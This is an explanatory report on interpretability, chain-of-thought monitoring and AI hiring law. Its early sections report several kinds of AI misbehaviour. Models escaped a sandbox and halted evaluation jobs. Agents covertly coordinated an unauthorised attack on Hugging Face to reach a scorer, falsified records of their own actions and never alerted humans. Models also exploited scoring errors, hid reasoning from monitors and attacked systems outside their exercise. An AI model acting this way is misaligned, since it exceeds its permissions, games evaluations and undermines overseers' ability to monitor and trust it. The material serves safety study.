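Developers publish a system card with each major model that describes how they tested it. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tried three methods it called experimental: attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and "activation oracles", language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

The methods had a larger role by April, when Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Earlier versions of the model had exceeded their instructions. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, one version escaped a restricted environment and publicised how, and another stopped several evaluation jobs when told to stop one. Features that Anthropic's researchers associated with concealment and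 strategic manipulation were active during some of these actions, even when the written reasoning showed no sign of either.

These labels need caution because a "concealment" feature could respond to the subject of concealment as well as to an intention to conceal. The finding is therefore a reason to investigate an action, but it doesn't prove a motive. Anthropic similarly concluded in June that Mythos 5 was aware that some reckless actions were transgressive while it carried them out.

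Internal inspection can also help show whether other tests can be trusted. In about 29% of the main behavioural tests, Mythos Preview's activations suggested that it suspected it was being tested. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of being tested in its next release, Claude Opus 4.7, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models. Some of the model's good behaviour in ordinary tests may therefore have depended on recognising that it was being tested.

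Anthropic found that result moderately concerning but still released Opus 4.7. Inspection probably came closest to controlling an internal decision. According to *Section 4a*, an independent summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment test, involving its interpretability researchers, before staff could use Mythos Preview in agentic tools.

In their published decisions, developers seem to have relied more on evidence from models' behaviour than on interpretability. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI based its confidence in releasing GPT-6 Astra that month on behavioural tests.

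### Whether chains of thought are faithful

Reading a model's chain of thought is much easier than tracing a circuit, but the chain of thought may leave out what determined the answer. For example, when Claude's hiring decisions changed with the applicant's name, its chain of thought gave other plausible reasons for them.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning included the information that had changed their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. The score was the share of switches with a mention, after correcting for switches expected by chance. If 100 answers switched, ten of them by chance,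 and 25 chains of thought mentioned the hint, the score would be 25/90, or 28%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% and DeepSeek R1 scored 39%, and both did worse on harder questions. Rewarding Claude for correct answers on difficult tasks raised its score at first, but the score levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, models learned to exploit errors in how their tasks were scored. They did so more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

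Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to study how Haiku produced one unfaithful explanation. They asked it to multiply a cosine by five and round down, and told it that the user had got 4. Haiku couldn't calculate the cosine, but it wrote that the value was about 0.8, which gives 4. The attribution graph showed that it had got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer.

These experiments used hints that a model can follow without written reasoning. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran similar experiments with clues too complicated to use without it, and the chains of thought almost always revealed the clues. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence about a long, difficult plan than about a bias that needs no written reasoning, as bias in hiring decisions usually doesn't.

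### Reasoning as evidence in the Hugging Face incident

Agents produced such long plans in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' raw chains of thought.

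The reasoning helped explain why the agents attacked. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and they wrongly believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. The investigators examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR concluded that the main aim was to understand the scorer, not to steal answers.

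Many agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Server logs could have shown what the agents did, but probably not that they knew it was unauthorised.

METR describes the weaknesses of the evidence in detail. No one could read transcripts of this length in six days, so the investigators left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. These analyst agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' own actions. The falsifications METR found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

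The investigators also had no access to the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. They could read the reasons the agents gave but couldn't change a prompt or an activation to test whether those reasons had caused the behaviour. OpenAI limited the investigation to the events themselves, which excluded how training had produced such behaviour. METR thinks a full investigation would also trace the causes in training and check whether the planned fixes address them. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that this could take months.

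### Less informative reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

In 2025 researchers from several companies, including OpenAI, described chain-of-thought monitoring as a valuable but "fragile" safeguard, as Gizmodo noted when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the model's **monitorability** had fallen substantially. Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor, usually a second model, can detect misbehaviour from what it is allowed to see.

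OpenAI scored each monitor by multiplying the rate at which it caught cases with the behaviour by the rate at which it cleared cases without it. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Monitors given only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Monitors given everything also generally did worse on Astra, but those given only actions did better.

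Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter, less informative reasoning, and the gap narrowed when it wrote more. Astra can also do more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, so its text is less likely to contain the evidence a monitor needs.

A second measure was how well Astra could control its reasoning text on request, for example by writing it only in lowercase. Among chains of thought of similar length, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. A model with this much control could also produce misleading reasoning. Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. The company hasn't established why the model's control increased.

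OpenAI released Astra because it behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most alignment tests. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, monitors raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still had fewer serious flags after OpenAI excluded those cases, but this check relies on the chain of thought, so it would miss a model that recognised a test without writing so.

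The reasoning was still informative in some outside tests. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises and watched for attacks on systems outside the exercise. Astra attacked such systems in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly prohibited it. In runs chosen as likely to lead to such attacks, Astra always considered in its reasoning what was allowed, but often attacked anyway.

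OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit a model without relying on its chain of thought. The company is studying monitors that read activations, and says it won't accept a further decline beyond some limit without new evidence that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

A monitor that reads a model's activations could apply a probe to the raw activations or to features from a sparse autoencoder. Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared the two at detecting harmful requests in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). Probes on the raw activations were almost perfect, even on kinds of request missing from their training data. Probes that used a few autoencoder features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar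 ones. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

One likely reason is that an autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly, so a probe trained only on its features can't use the information the autoencoder loses. After these results, the DeepMind team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in its research.

Other comparisons were also discouraging. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on 113 datasets, including under difficult conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels. Autoencoder features performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering Gemma-2 models towards chosen topics, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked best.

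Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied later in 2025 that many steering experiments had used the wrong features. Some features respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on the output. Choosing features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective, bringing it roughly level with methods that learn from labelled examples.

Peng, Movva and colleagues replied more broadly in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). A developer who wants to detect harmful requests can collect examples and train a probe. She can't do that for a problem nobody has thought of, but an autoencoder gives her a list of features to search. OpenAI's discovery of the feature behind malicious answers and the audit for a hidden objective both fit this argument. It's harder to show that autoencoders are the best tool for discovery,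 because researchers rarely report how many searches found nothing.

### Full understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to understand models completely. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a target for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. OpenAI's Leo Gao defended the goal of full understanding later that year in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that developers who know why a model behaves well can better predict what it will do in situations they haven't tested. Two models can pass the same tests for different reasons, and only one may stay safe after release.

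Gao and colleagues have tried to make the task easier by training models in which most weights are zero. For simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models of similar ability, so people could trace them much more completely. But the sparse models need far more computing power to reach the same performance, and nobody has built a leading commercial model this way.

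Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend more modest aims in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They found progress towards complete reverse-engineering disappointing, and prefer to start from a specific safety problem, try the simplest method first and measure whether it helps. By that standard, suppressing a model's awareness of tests and the edit that nearly removed racial gaps from hiring decisions would both count as successes, even if nobody can explain the rest of the network.

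The modest approach has produced more tools that developers use, but it can't show that a model is free of deception. A probe detects only what someone trained it to detect, and an unwanted mechanism could be in the part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to reproduce. Nanda accepts this and argues for treating interpretability as one safeguard among several. Those who want full understanding hope to rule out such mechanisms eventually, but their method gives satisfying insight on a quarter of short prompts, so they can't yet do this for any commercial model.

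## Legal duties to test and to explain

Most of the tests described so far were either voluntary or run by outsiders without the companies' help. Some laws, however, forbid certain disparities, require employers to publish test results, or entitle people to reasons for a decision. Their value depends partly on whether fairness and interpretability methods can supply what the laws require.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

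US employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. **Disparate treatment** means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. **Disparate impact** means using a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group more than another without sufficient justification.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the three parts of a disparate-impact claim in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The applicant must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disparity. Under Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination by race and sex, the employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer equally well with a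 smaller disparity.

Fairness methods are useful at the beginning and end of this process. An auditor can measure the disparity, and a developer can retrain the model with another target or constraint to see whether the disparity shrinks, as the researchers did with the hospital software. For its defence, the employer needs evidence that people with high scores do the job better, and comparing selection rates can't provide it.

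Disparate treatment is harder to prove with these methods. A matched-pair test can show that a name changed a model's decision, but the legal question is what the company intended. Lin noted that even showing the company knew its policy harmed a group isn't enough to prove intent.

#### The four-fifths rule

The federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule date from 1978. If a tool selects 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the impact ratio is 30/50 = 0.6. This is below 0.8, so an agency would generally regard it as evidence of disparate impact, though the employer could still justify the tool. Under the guidelines, a ratio above 0.8 can also indicate disparate impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

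The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. A tool that selects 75% of one group and 90% of another passes with a ratio of 0.83, although it rejects the first group two and a half times as often.

#### When a correction is unlawful

Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even to correct a disparity. In the earlier hiring example, the simplest way to achieve equal opportunity was a cut-off of 7 for one group and 5 for the other. That would probably be illegal if the groups were men and women.

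An employer can also break the law by discarding a test because of its racial impact. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after seeing that hardly any Black candidates would be promoted. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case if it had used the results.

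The court didn't object to employers designing a fairer test before anyone takes it, so changes to the training data or the target are easier to defend than changes to the results. Constrained training is in between, since it uses people's groups to build the model but not to decide about an applicant. The legal position of editing a language model's activations is even less clear, because the edit applies the same formula to every applicant, but a developer calculates that formula from differences between racial groups.

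#### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

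An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue. But they usually have to start a lawsuit to get an employer's records, which the EEOC can demand during an investigation. The retreat from enforcement also affects disparate-impact claims, which suit algorithms best because it is much easier to prove a disparity with statistics than to prove intent.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent private case shows how hard it can be to get the statistics. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 through software from Workday, a human resources company, and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

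Workday argued that anti-discrimination law didn't cover it because it only supplied software. In July 2024 Lin ruled that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated applicant screening to it. A spreadsheet company wouldn't be liable if an employer used its program to filter out applicants over 40, because the spreadsheet plays no part in choosing whom to hire. Lin also considered a vendor that sells a tool it knows rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, but doesn't tell the employers. If that vendor couldn't be liable, it seemed that nobody would be.

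The judge let the disparate-impact claims proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because Mobley had given no facts suggesting Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. He could ask to revive those claims if evidence emerged.

#### The proxy allegations

Mobley alleges that software can infer protected attributes from features such as postcode and college. Lin found it plausible that the tools could have detected his race and age from his résumé, which showed a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. Karvonen and Marks later found that a college can affect a language model's decisions, but their experiment didn't involve Workday's tools, and the models favoured candidates linked to Morehouse, which is the opposite of the bias Mobley alleges.

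Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, says Workday's tools discriminated against her because of asthma and past cancer, according to HR Dive. Her amended complaint alleges that such tools can detect medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed this claim and claims under California law to continue. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans only because the plaintiffs didn't have permission to add it.

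These rulings concern whether the allegations are plausible enough to proceed, so they aren't evidence that the tools discriminate. A man can be rejected 100 times for many reasons, and his experience alone can't show how often the tools reject other Black or older applicants.

#### Who holds the evidence

Workday says it has tested its tools for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see the results. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the results, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. Mentioning the bias testing in a public fact sheet did not waive the privilege. These details come from *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood.

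Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because it had no right to obtain those records on demand, though some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. But she ordered Workday to give the plaintiffs the reports it had submitted to federal employment agencies, because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them represent everyone affected, potentially millions of people. Workday opposed the request on 10 November. It also asked her to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had already joined the age claim, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Workday argues that each customer configures the software differently and that the plaintiffs haven't shown that its tools assessed most of the applications.

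Testing hiring software only once may miss a disparity, because disparities can depend on the cut-off and on what the recruiter does afterwards. Still, if customers use the same underlying score, an error in that score could affect applicants to all of them.

Workday denies discriminating. A spokesperson told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its tools consider only qualifications and that customers make the hiring decisions. No court has ruled on the merits, and Lin has scheduled a hearing on the class action for March 2027.

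### New York City's bias audits

Under Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the rate is the share of each group that scores above the sample's overall median. Any employer that records applicants' sex and race or ethnicity can supply these simple calculations.

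The median may be far from the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 52% of the men and 48% of the women score above the median. The published ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, and that group includes 14% of the men and 6% of the women, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.43.

The audit doesn't cover age or disability, two of the attributes in Mobley's case. It also has no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone sue under other laws.

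#### Compliance and enforcement

*Null Compliance*, a 2024 paper by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider can't tell whether an employer has no such tool or is ignoring the law.

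New York's state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, and the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but they have little effect if the city waits for complaints, because many applicants don't know that an employer used AI. Experts told Reuters that this may also explain why there have been few lawsuits (Boursorama, *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*).

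### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new version, signed on 14 May 2026, removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Ordinary discrimination law still applies. The main requirements are now notices, explanations, human review and a right to correct personal data, in place of impact assessments.

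Colorado's law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas including jobs, credit, housing and education. Under rules proposed in August 2026, a company would have 30 days after an adverse decision to state the principal reasons and describe the roles of the tool and any human reviewer. The rules would also presume that a score influenced a decision if a reviewer saw the score and the decision agreed with it, unless the company can show otherwise (Mondaq, *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws*, 2026).

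That could encourage companies to record a reviewer's independent judgement. The apartment-price experiments suggest that the reviewer should give that judgement before seeing the score. A form completed afterwards might record only that the reviewer agreed with the score.

Colorado's law probably wouldn't cover a model like the Dutch benefits scorecard. The law excludes fraud prevention, and Colorado's law department considers state and local governments exempt, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and rejected applicants can't sue under it, which the privacy group EPIC criticises in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

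The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company xAI could still block it. The October draft of the rules wasn't final. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise isn't binding, and asks that the rules apply no sooner than twelve months after their final publication.

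### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders had to explain refusals long before SHAP or LIME existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The official interpretation suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

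The same interpretation describes two ways for a lender with a scoring system to choose the reasons. It can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 15 for time in her job:

| | Income | Time in job | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 20 | 15 | |
| Average of those who only just passed | 28 | 18 | Income (8 points) |
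| Average of all applicants | 24 | 22 | Time in job (7 points) |

Both answers are acceptable. Like SHAP values, they depend on the choice of comparison group. With a dozen factors and only four reasons, that choice can determine which factors the applicant hears about.

A feature attribution can supply the list of reasons a lender needs, but only if it is faithful to the model. Observational SHAP can attribute part of a prediction to a feature the model never used, so a lender that copied its list into letters to applicants could give them a false reason.

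The notice doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, or what would have changed the decision. "Length of employment" may be an adequate reason even if she doesn't know whether two more years would be enough. She could learn that from a counterfactual explanation, but it might include only the easiest change and omit another principal reason, so it can't simply replace the list of principal reasons.

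### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the court explained what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

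The court suggested that one option is to explain to what extent different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A single statement such as "you would have been accepted with an income of £45,000" may not be enough, because it gives one route to acceptance without describing the principles behind the decision. Several counterfactuals, along with a description of which data the company used, would be a better answer.

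The applicant wouldn't learn from a chart of SHAP values what would have led to acceptance, and she may not understand the chart any better than a formula.

The company also can't withhold an explanation just by claiming its model is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This at least lets an independent expert check whether the explanation is faithful.

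#### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, including systems for hiring, credit and public benefits. Unlike the GDPR right, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

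Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. These duties include checking training data for possible bias. Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, so people probably won't be able to rely on it much before those dates.

Neither a feature attribution nor a counterfactual explanation is enough to satisfy Article 86 if a person made the final decision. Suppose a caseworker sees a risk score of 0.8, reads the file and refuses a benefit because a document is missing. SHAP could explain the score, but the main element of the decision is the missing document. To explain the system's role, the organisation would need a record of whether the caseworker would have opened the file without the score.

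| Rule | What it requires | Feature attribution | Counterfactual explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit notices | Specific principal reasons | Can supply them if faithful | Not required, and may omit a reason |
| GDPR after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Procedure and principles applied to the person's data | Rarely enough alone | Close to the court's suggestion |
| Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Covers the score only | Covers the score only, unless it includes the human's part |

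### Evidence or paperwork

The case for these duties is that organizations seldom volunteer evidence against themselves. The Dutch data protection authority could prove how the benefits office had used citizenship only because the authority had the power to demand the scorecards. A duty to give reasons can also help a lender find its own mistakes, because an employee may notice if hundreds of letters contain a reason that makes no financial sense.

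The threat of legal action can also make evidence harder to obtain. After the ruling on Workday's bias tests, Maatman and colleagues advised companies to run such tests under lawyers' direction to keep the results privileged. A company might still fix the problems it finds, and without privilege it might not have run the tests, but applicants, customers and researchers don't see the results.

California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, give companies a reason to disclose more about their anti-bias testing. When a company defends itself against a discrimination claim, the rules treat as relevant whether it tested for bias, how good the testing was, and what it found. A company that wanted to rely on good results would probably have to give up legal privilege over them.

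A company can meet some of these duties without changing any decisions. In New York, an employer can publish a poor impact ratio every year. In Colorado, a lender could send every rejected applicant an accurate reason even if its model rejected one group twice as often as another. An applicant in New York may be able to see the group figures, but the law doesn't entitle her to know why the tool rejected her.
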